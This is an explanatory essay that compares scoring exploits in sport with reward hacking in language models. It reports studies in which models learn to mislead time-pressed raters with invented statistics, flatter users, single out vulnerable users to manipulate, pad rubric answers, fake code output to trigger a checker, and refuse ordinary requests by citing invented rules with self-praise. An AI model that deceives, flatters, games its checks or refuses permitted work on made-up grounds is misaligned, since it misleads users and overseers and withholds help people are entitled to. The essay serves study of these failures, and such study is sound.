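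Judges alone used to score punches, but where fighters wear gloves with sensors, a punch now needs both a strong enough reading and a judge's confirmation. A trick has to get past both, which should make it harder to exploit either. But a good punch must also satisfy both. If the glove and the judge each recognised 80% of good punches, and their errors were unrelated, only 64% would score. USA Taekwondo's *WT Kyorugi Updates* (2026) says that events with these gloves will have a single judge at the mat, so no second judge can outvote a mistaken one.

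In June 2026, World Taekwondo increased the penalty for a tactic that vest sensors cannot detect. A fighter who is ahead in the last seconds of a round can run away, fall over or step out of the area. This used to give the opponent one point, but now gives them two if it happens in the last ten seconds. A fighter leading by two points could previously step out and still win the round, but doing so now ties the score. Coaches also received a card they can use to request a check of equipment they suspect is faulty, but their fighter is penalized if the equipment is working.

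*An Update on the Rule and Scoring Equipment Modification Issues* surveyed national team coaches and coaches of Korean school and university teams. Most preferred the sensors to human judging, despite the harm they saw to technique. Moenig himself credits the sensors with ending accusations of match manipulation and greatly reducing disputes over scores. All fighters can at least study the same vest and adapt to it, whereas a biased judge helps only one side.

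### The flick in foil fencing

Fencing went through a similar change decades earlier. In foil, a fencer scores by hitting the opponent's trunk with the point of the blade. Judges watched for these hits until electric scoring arrived at the world championships in 1955 and the Olympics in 1956. The tip of an electric foil is a spring-loaded button, and pressing it with about 500 grams of force sets off a light. Fencers wear a metallic jacket over the target so that the machine registers hits on the trunk differently from hits elsewhere.

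The foil began as a practice weapon for a thrusting sword, but the scoring machine measures only pressure on the tip, so it registers a whip the same way as a thrust. Fencers learned to snap the wrist so that the flexible blade bent over the opponent's guard and the point landed on the shoulder or back. By the 1990s this "flick" was common among top fencers. Many referees encouraged it by treating a fencer who advanced with a bent arm, ready to flick, as the attacker. In foil, the attacker gets the point when both fencers hit. The flick was legal and took great skill, but critics objected that it would have done little damage with a real sword.

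Around 2005 the International Fencing Federation changed the scoring machines so that the tip had to stay down for about 14 milliseconds to register a hit, up from a few milliseconds at most. A flicked point often bounces off sooner than that, while a solid thrust stays down long enough. Because the federation changed the machines instead of banning the flick, referees did not have to decide which hits counted as flicks.

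Flicks became less common but did not disappear. Fencers learned to land them more squarely, often on the shoulder, so the tip stayed down long enough to register. Straight attacks became more attractive, although fencers complained that the stricter threshold also missed some good thrusts.

The federation also shortened the time in which the second fencer's hit could register, from about 750 milliseconds after the first hit to about 300. Many fencers associate this change with the flick, but it also changed the value of unrelated moves. Suppose a fencer blocks an attack and takes the right to reply, but the attacker jabs again and lands first, and the reply lands 400 milliseconds later. Both lights used to come on, and the referee could award the point to the fencer who had blocked, but with the shorter window the machine doesn't register the reply. Defenders therefore had to answer at once,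 and attackers had more reason to keep jabbing after a block.

### A switch in the handle

At the 1976 Montreal Olympics, the Soviet athlete Boris Onishchenko fenced in the modern pentathlon with a switch hidden in the handle of his épée, so he could score without touching his opponent. When the tip of an electric épée hits something, it closes a circuit between wires that run down the blade, and a light comes on. Onishchenko's switch closed the same circuit.

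During a bout with Jim Fox of Great Britain, the scoring light came on although Onishchenko's blade did not seem to have reached Fox. Fox protested, and officials took the weapon away, examined it and disqualified Onishchenko from the Games. This also ended the Soviet team's chances, and Britain won the team gold medal.

A fencer who flicks really hits the opponent, but the machine rewards that kind of hit too generously. Onishchenko produced a false signal, much as a language model can pass a test by rewriting it. Changing the timing would not have stopped him, because he could have held the switch down for longer. Catching him took a person who could see the gap between the blade and the opponent, and an inspection of the weapon.

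### Counting punches in Olympic boxing

Olympic boxing automated the counting of punches without putting sensors in the gloves. In a final at the 1988 Seoul Olympics, three of five judges gave the fight to Park Si-hun of South Korea over the American Roy Jones Jr., although by one count Jones had landed 86 punches to Park's 32. The sport's federation, AIBA, responded with computer scoring, which it used at the Olympics from 1992. Each of five judges had a button for each boxer and pressed it when they saw that boxer land a clean punch. The computer counted the punch only if at least three judges pressed for the same boxer within about a second.

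Requiring three of the five judges to press the button made it harder for one biased judge to decide a bout, but it also favoured punches that were easy to see. Suppose each judge independently notices a long, straight punch to the head 90% of the time and a short punch to the body 30% of the time. The chance that at least three judges press the button is about 99% for the head punch and 16% for the body punch. A threefold difference in how often each judge notices the punch becomes a sixfold difference in how often it scores. Judges also could not press fast enough to record every blow in a rapid combination.

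Coaches and commentators widely complained that boxers had adapted to push-button computer scoring. Boxers threw single, clear punches to the head, kept a high guard and moved away once they were ahead. They put less work into body punches and close-range fighting, which still mattered in a fight but rarely scored points. All of these choices were legal. It is hard to say how much of the change the scoring system caused, because the number and length of rounds also changed several times in those years.

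AIBA modified the computer scoring system after the 2008 Olympics and dropped it in 2013. Judges went back to scoring whole rounds, with ten points for the winner and usually nine for the loser, and could again give credit for body punches, pressure and control of the fight. They could also favour one boxer again without having to record punches that had not landed. At the 2016 Olympics AIBA sent several officials home after disputed decisions, and in 2021 an investigation led by the lawyer Richard McLaren concluded that officials had manipulated bouts there. The investigation traced the roots of the problem to before 2013, so computer scoring had not prevented corruption either. AIBA also removed headguards from men's elite bouts in 2013, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two changes on how boxers fight.

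## What do language models exploit in human raters and in models trained to judge like them?

Olympic boxers under push-button scoring favoured punches that the judges could easily see. Language models trained on human approval face a similar incentive, because people can reward only the qualities they notice in an answer. Paying people to rate millions of answers would cost too much, so the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on people's ratings and uses it to rate answers in their place. If people consistently make the same mistake, the reward model can learn it and the language model can learn to exploit it.

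### Wrong answers that people believe

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five freelancers evaluated the reading answers, with three minutes for each question, and ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

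These people took no part in the training. For the reading task, the researchers trained the policy against two reward models. The specific one was built from earlier human evaluations of similar answers, and the general one from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For programming, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers used two because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

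| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| People's error rate, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| People's error rate, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more accurate. With the specific reward, people did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before, using the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

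Before training, the model often defended wrong answers with irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it convinced people by inventing statistics or picking out misleading passages. Its wrong programs became more tangled and harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

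The time limit probably made persuasion more effective. At 250 words a minute, the passage alone would take about 15 minutes to read, so people with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. The programming result is less certain than the reading result because it comes from only ten students and barely reached statistical significance. The reward for programming was in effect a tiny test suite, though it agreed with human evaluations almost as well as two people agreed with each other.

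Wen and colleagues also trained the same starting models with a reward for exact correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading answers. The models were small and dated from 2023, so we can infer little about current systems from their error rates, but models still have an incentive to persuade wherever raters can't fully check an answer.

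### Flattery

People also reward answers that please them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising poor ideas and endorsing worrying decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. That May, it said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed.

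OpenAI's tests had not caught the model's flattery. The model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that training had increased.

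In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025, participants who discussed personal conflicts with a model rated flattering replies as higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. The flattering replies also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, effects that a thumbs-up rating would not measure.

Models can also learn whom to flatter. In experiments first reported in late 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest, so a spot check of typical conversations would probably find nothing wrong. In 2025, Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, and a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14%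 more deceptive marketing. Language models played the users and customers in both experiments, so the results show what models can learn from training on approval, but not how often real people would reward that behavior.

### When a reward model stops helping

A policy can keep raising its score from a reward model long after its answers have stopped improving. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used its comparisons to train and test smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise a policy against a small reward model while tracking the true reward.

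They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward R follows

R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly the gain erodes. Each method has its own values of a and b, which also depend on the reward model. The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

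Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n determines d.

| Answers sampled | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/2b, or about 150 samples. Beyond that, each extra sample raises the winning answer's expected score from the reward model but lowers its expected true reward. With 60,000 samples, the winning answer is worse on average than with ten. These numbers are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

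For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.5, it reaches 1.36 at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. The two methods use up KL divergence very differently, so the same d doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation.

Random errors alone would not produce this rise and fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The true reward would then keep rising, by half as much as the score. A fall requires something else, such as a systematic error. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

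Larger reward models and those trained on more data were more resistant to overoptimization. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, since it did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in performance.

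The newest work relates the peak to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the true reward that grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence. At first the gain depends on how far the policy moves, but eventually the data set the limit. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise that limit by about 41%, and doubling it would take a trillion.

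Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The formula explained about 95 to 99% of the variation in peak reward, even when a third of the labels were randomly reversed. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They selected and reweighted existing answers, so they have not yet shown that the formula holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

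Both studies used a model as the source of true reward, so neither captures the mistakes people make when they say what they want. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold once models could.

### Judging models with a known bias

Developers can ask a general language model to score answers, often against a rubric (a list of criteria for the task), instead of training a reward model on preferences. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such judging models and other verifiers and found, as the theory predicts, that errors do the most harm when the policy can exploit them. In one experiment it describes, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers that the judging model accepted.

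It is usually hard to tell when exploitation starts, because nobody knows all of a judging model's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias. One judging model scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, a fixed layout and self-praise. The researchers tested each feature on both instruction-following and medical tasks, for a total of eight training runs.

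The table gives the step at which the policy clearly began to exploit the bonus. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation.

| Rewarded feature | Instructions: first exploited | Odds ratio | Medical: first exploited | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | never | – | step 68 | 1.02 |
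| Particular words | step 116 | 1.09 | step 91 | 0.91 |
| Fixed layout | step 301 | 0.86 | never | – |
| Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 | step 460 | 0.57 |

Within each task, the policy was quicker to exploit features that were already associated with good answers. Training would have reinforced those features even without the bonus, so the policy produced them more often and received the bonus. It took much longer to exploit self-praise, which was at first associated with bad answers. This pattern rests on only three exploited features per task, but it fits the theory that a policy must produce a violation before training can reinforce it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find them in time.

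Some features are also harder to produce. When asked directly, the untrained model produced the fixed layout in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. After the policy discovered the layout bonus, it took about 140 more steps to raise the layout's share from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus did not speed this up.

When self-praise earned a bonus, the model's measured reward increased, but it lost some of its original ability. Its score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test and from 42.8 to 36.1 on the medical test. The same model trained without the bonus improved on both tests, to 33.3 and 47.4.

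### Medical answers that satisfy the rubric

Judging models also have blind spots that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions, with either a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

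With the weak judging model, the share of new credits that were given wrongly grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger model, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The starting figure of 39% may overstate the problem. Before training, wrong acceptances made up only about 10% of the weak model's medical verdicts. New credits contain more errors because when a judging model's verdict on a borderline criterion switches back and forth, each switch to acceptance counts as a new credit. The rise to 65% could also be partly because the policy was making fewer real improvements, which would make errors a larger share of new credits.

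Other results make exploitation the more likely explanation. The scores given by the weak model kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, an independent medical test, the policy trained with the weak model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger model was still improving at the end. But the panel is also made up of models, which may share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judging models make such similar mistakes that they provide only about two independent votes.

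The judging model wrongly credited criteria in three ways, each accounting for about a third of the errors. It accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, credited claims the answer never stated, or accepted something on the right topic that missed the specific point. The mix barely changed during training, so the policy produced more of the same kinds of error. The stronger judging model made about a seventh as many errors, in much the same proportions.

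Better judging did not fix gaps in the rubric. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort went to the rewarded part of the work.

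Models can also exploit the way a rubric adds up its criteria. If every criterion earns separate credit, an answer can make up for missing a vital one by meeting several minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) quotes a medical answer in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. In that paper's experiment, training on separately scored criteria made answers less appropriate, by physicians' standards, than the untrained model's. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned credit only if it met all the criteria in a group, recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost none.

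### Judging models that reason

A judging model that reasons before scoring an answer might seem harder to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the final evaluator and trained smaller judging models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were also trained on the evaluator's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

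Policies trained against judging models that did not reason earned nearly full marks from those models, but the policies' scores from the final evaluator rose and then fell. This happened with judging models of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though later with larger ones. Policies trained against reasoning models scored well with both the judging model and the final evaluator, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the training had been less successful than the scores suggested.

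One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse ordinary requests. It cited an invented rule against the request, then added an assessment praising the refusal. The final evaluator did not check whether the rule existed, and did not distinguish the policy's self-assessment from independent evidence of quality. Rewriting the evaluator's instructions to warn against this tactic did not stop it.

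The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored lower, 39.1%, on the section with harder prompts. But a second policy, trained with a judging model that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts.

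The judging models' accuracy before policy training did little to predict which of them would produce policies that fooled the final evaluator. On a 100-point measure of agreement with that evaluator, the largest non-reasoning model scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 85.9, yet only the reasoning model produced such policies. Another reasoning model of the same size, trained without the evaluator's written reasoning, scored 85.1, and its policies fooled only the judging model itself. The first reasoning model may therefore have learned the evaluator's blind spots along with its reasoning, which would make the evaluator less able to catch the resulting exploits.

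The exploit also appeared late. The policies' scores from the final evaluator rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. A smooth curve fitted to the early steps would not have predicted the jump, a kind of failure Gao and colleagues had warned about.

### A fault found and repaired

Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, tests how well models carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or ordering a cab. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a list of correct actions. It requires exact matches for details such as account numbers and uses a judging model for free text such as messages.

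Meta's 2025 report on the underlying platform describes how an agent exploited an early version during training. In search tasks, the only action checked was the agent's message giving its answer to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code, until the judging model accepted answers that it should have rejected. The judging model checked for the right content but did not separately check whether the message made sense as a reply. The researchers found the fault by reading the agent's messages and added a check for it.

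*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared the verifier with human labels on 450 attempts. The verifier agreed with people on 98% of them, and 99% of the attempts it passed were correct. A judging model working alone agreed with people on 72%, and 53% of the attempts it passed were correct. The verifier's exact checks leave an agent less room to earn credit through its wording. But these figures come from a fixed set of attempts, so they can't rule out that another agent trained against the repaired verifier would find a new exploit.

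### Do people and judging models have different blind spots?

| Who or what judges | What escapes notice | What the policy learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| People short of time | false evidence, subtle flaws in reasoning | persuasive arguments, code that is hard to read |
| People rating their own chats | whether they deserve the praise | flattery |
| Judging models with a rubric | missing parts of a requirement, errors the rubric omits | long answers that touch on every topic |
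| Judging models that reason | made-up rules, self-assessment posing as evidence | refusals that argue for their own merit |

People seem more vulnerable to persuasion and flattery, while judging models seem more vulnerable to surface features. A strong judging model gave high marks to a refusal to write an essay, but someone who had asked for the essay would notice the refusal at once. A judging model has no feelings to flatter, and it could read all of a long passage that a person with three minutes could not finish. The two kinds of vulnerability overlap, because reward models learn from human ratings and can pick up people's weakness for length or confidence.

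A direct comparison of human and model raters would require training the same model on both kinds of judgement. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google came close in 2023, when they trained a summarising model twice, once with a reward model based on people's preferences and once with one based on a language model's. People preferred the first version's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time and the second version's 71% of the time, with no clear favourite between the two. In samples the researchers read, the first version sometimes invented details that the second did not, and the second was sometimes less coherent. That would fit a difference in the raters' blind spots, but it was an impression from examples, and the researchers did not measure how often either version misled its raters.

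## What do language models learn from programs that check their answers?

Programs that check answers make mistakes, and the mistakes depend on what the programs test. Argument and flattery have no effect on a program that compares a number with an answer key, and Gupta and Joshi note that developers have widely assumed such checks are hard to game.

An answer checker extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference. Most of its mistakes are rejections of correct answers, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but they reject 7 to 14% of correct answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Test suites for code more often make the opposite mistake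 and accept incorrect programs.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | slower learning, sometimes a lower final accuracy |
| Missed violations that the model can learn to trigger | progress stops early, or accuracy collapses |
| Systematic errors that the model cannot exploit | a gradual loss of accuracy, or almost no effect |
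| Systematic false alarms that the model can avoid | slower learning while the model finds answers that pass |

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a checker makes only random errors, accepting a share r⁺ of wrong answers and rejecting a share r⁻ of correct ones. A wrong answer has a true reward of 0 and earns r⁺ on average. A correct answer has a true reward of 1 and earns 1 − r⁻ on average. One formula covers both:

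expected reward = r⁺ + (1 − r⁺ − r⁻) × true reward

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate r⁺ and rejects correct ones at rate r⁻. Training compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so the r⁺ included in every answer's expected reward cancels out. The errors only multiply the expected gap between correct and wrong answers by J = 1 − r⁺ − r⁻, which statisticians call Youden's index. If r⁺ is 0.2 and r⁻ is 0.1, J is 0.7. When two of eight answers are correct, a perfect checker puts each correct answer 0.75 above the group's average, while the faulty checker puts it 0.525 above on average, or 70% as far. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this signal again but not its direction.

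*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model will learn if J is positive, drift if J is zero and get worse if J is negative. It also predicts that when J is positive, noise changes how long learning takes but not its final result. The paper tested these predictions on Python coding tasks.

A KL penalty changes the second prediction, because the model stops changing once any further gain in reward would be offset by the penalty. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β). Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.25. Training with a perfect checker (J = 1) would raise that to about 93%, but a checker with J = 0.5 would raise it only to about 65%, however long training lasted.

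Training also eventually stops, so slower learning can mean a worse model. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model in the *Rate or Fate?* experiments scored 20.8 with a perfect checker. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were missed violations. The formula treats those two cases as equal, so it is incomplete.

### Reversing 40% of the marks

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested how random grading errors affect training on mathematics problems. They trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on questions with known answers and reversed the marks on a random share of the questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned 1 and every correct answer earned 0.

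The model started at about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It peaked at 75.85% with correct marks and at 72.02% when the researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions. At that rate, r⁺ and r⁻ are both 0.4, so J is 0.2. The signal is a fifth as strong but still favours correct answers. When the researchers reversed the marks on half the questions, J fell to zero and training collapsed.

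Other models are less robust to wrong marks. Gupta and Joshi report that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when the marks were reversed for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. They also cite an experiment on coding tasks in which reversing the marks of 10% of individual answers did more harm than reversing all the marks in 15% of groups. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a few wrong marks within a group still leave some correct answers rewarded.

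Part of Qwen's tolerance may come from what it already knew. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". The model's accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, so training seems to have brought out reasoning habits it already had. Accuracy then declined because the model kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after finding the right answer.

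MATH-500 scores may also overstate these models' ability. Given the first 60% of each problem, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems before. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that such gains did not carry over to Llama or to OLMo, a family of open models. The formula predicts no learning from random rewards, because J is zero, and researchers still disagree about why they helped. The result with 40% of marks reversed is therefore good evidence that some models tolerate random errors, but a poor guide to how much error another model could tolerate.

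### Planting errors in a perfect checker

To avoid memorised questions, Egashira and colleagues generated new sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these perfectly, so the researchers could add one error at a time and still know every answer's true reward. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 sums per step, then tested them on 500 new sums.

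| What the checker did | Qwen, correct answers | OLMo, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Marked every answer correctly | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
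| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half its correct answers. Rejecting correct answers because of their format did almost no damage, because the models learned to write their answers another way. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language.

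The two trigger words had different effects. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then worked through the sum much as before. Once nearly every answer contained the word and earned full marks, there were few differences in reward for the models to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the models began to write code for the sum and then made up its output. The checker rewarded the invented numbers, and the models lost the arithmetic ability they had started with.

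The pattern held across three repeats with different random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B. But an instruction-tuned model, one already trained to follow requests, never wrote "python", so the error did not affect it.

### Which errors does a model find?

Two quantities help predict what a trigger will do. One is how often the untrained model produces it. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than the rest. Egashira and colleagues calculate each answer's advantage using a perfect checker, then average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a sum and two are correct. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a phrase appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage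 is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33.

The researchers planted dozens of three-word phrases, one per training run, in OLMo's checker. Four of them show the pattern.

| Phrase the checker accepted | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
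| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The first two phrases occur in sound working, so the model could use them and still get sums right, but it stopped improving early. "Reason step by" came from the instructions, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering, and its true reward fell almost to zero. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and the model stopped using it as its arithmetic improved.

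A trigger can also fail because the checker rewards it too rarely. When the checker rewarded "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as normal. A model that wrote code and guessed would have earned about 0.5 per answer, while doing the arithmetic eventually earned around 0.9. When the checker rewarded the trigger 80% of the time, the two rewards were much closer. Qwen began to collapse, then started to recover after about 100 steps but did not fully catch up. This fits the theory's prediction that an unreliable blind spot is harder to exploit. At the start, however, when the models got only a fifth of sums right, even the weaker trigger earned more than doing the arithmetic.

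Some checker errors are hard to trigger. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the models usually exploited the error only partly. They exploited it more when the range was wide or close to 300 tokens, the length their answers tended towards anyway.

The researchers could learn little about these effects from the checker's initial error rate. In one test, they changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided range probably pulls a model away from the correct answer, which is in the middle of the range when the checker accepts near misses on both sides.

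### Higher marks for worse explanations

Egashira and colleagues chose triggers that no sensible developer would reward, whereas *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* examines flaws that resemble real shortcuts in checking. Its experiments train models to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block requests to a computer system. Suppose such a program blocks anyone without administrator rights from sending private data outside the company. The decision depends on the person's role, the type of data and the destination, so a good explanation cites those three features and no others.

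Each request has ten features, which give 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to work out exactly which features matter in every case. The true reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation includes:

true reward = 2PR/(P + R)

with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. An explanation that cites the three relevant features scores 1. One that cites those three and five others has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, and scores about 0.55.

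One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowers the checker's score, so the model learned to pad its explanations. By the end of training, it cited about eight features when three were enough. Its measured reward reached 0.940, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training the same model on the exact reward raised its true reward to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

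| Reward used in training | Final true reward (start: 0.731) |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Access rules with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Exact reward, misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |

The model learned almost nothing from the checker that checked only the decision. Nearly every answer already had the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all the answers in a group earned the same reward. The checker with a missing rule did little harm, because it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

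Random misreading did about as much damage as the padding exploit when the checker had a 15% chance of misreading each feature. It read ten features per explanation, so this affected about 80% of explanations. With a 5% chance per feature, the damage was milder and the model still reached 0.821. Checkers that scored answers too generously did roughly 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that scored too harshly, relative to how often each ranked a worse explanation above a better one.

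The size of the harm is uncertain. In the first set of runs, the estimated harm from the padding exploit was 0.218, compared with exact-reward training. In ten repeats with different software, models and settings, the estimates ranged from 0.017 to 0.096. All ten were positive, but only seven were clearly distinguishable from zero. None of the models had more than about four billion parameters.

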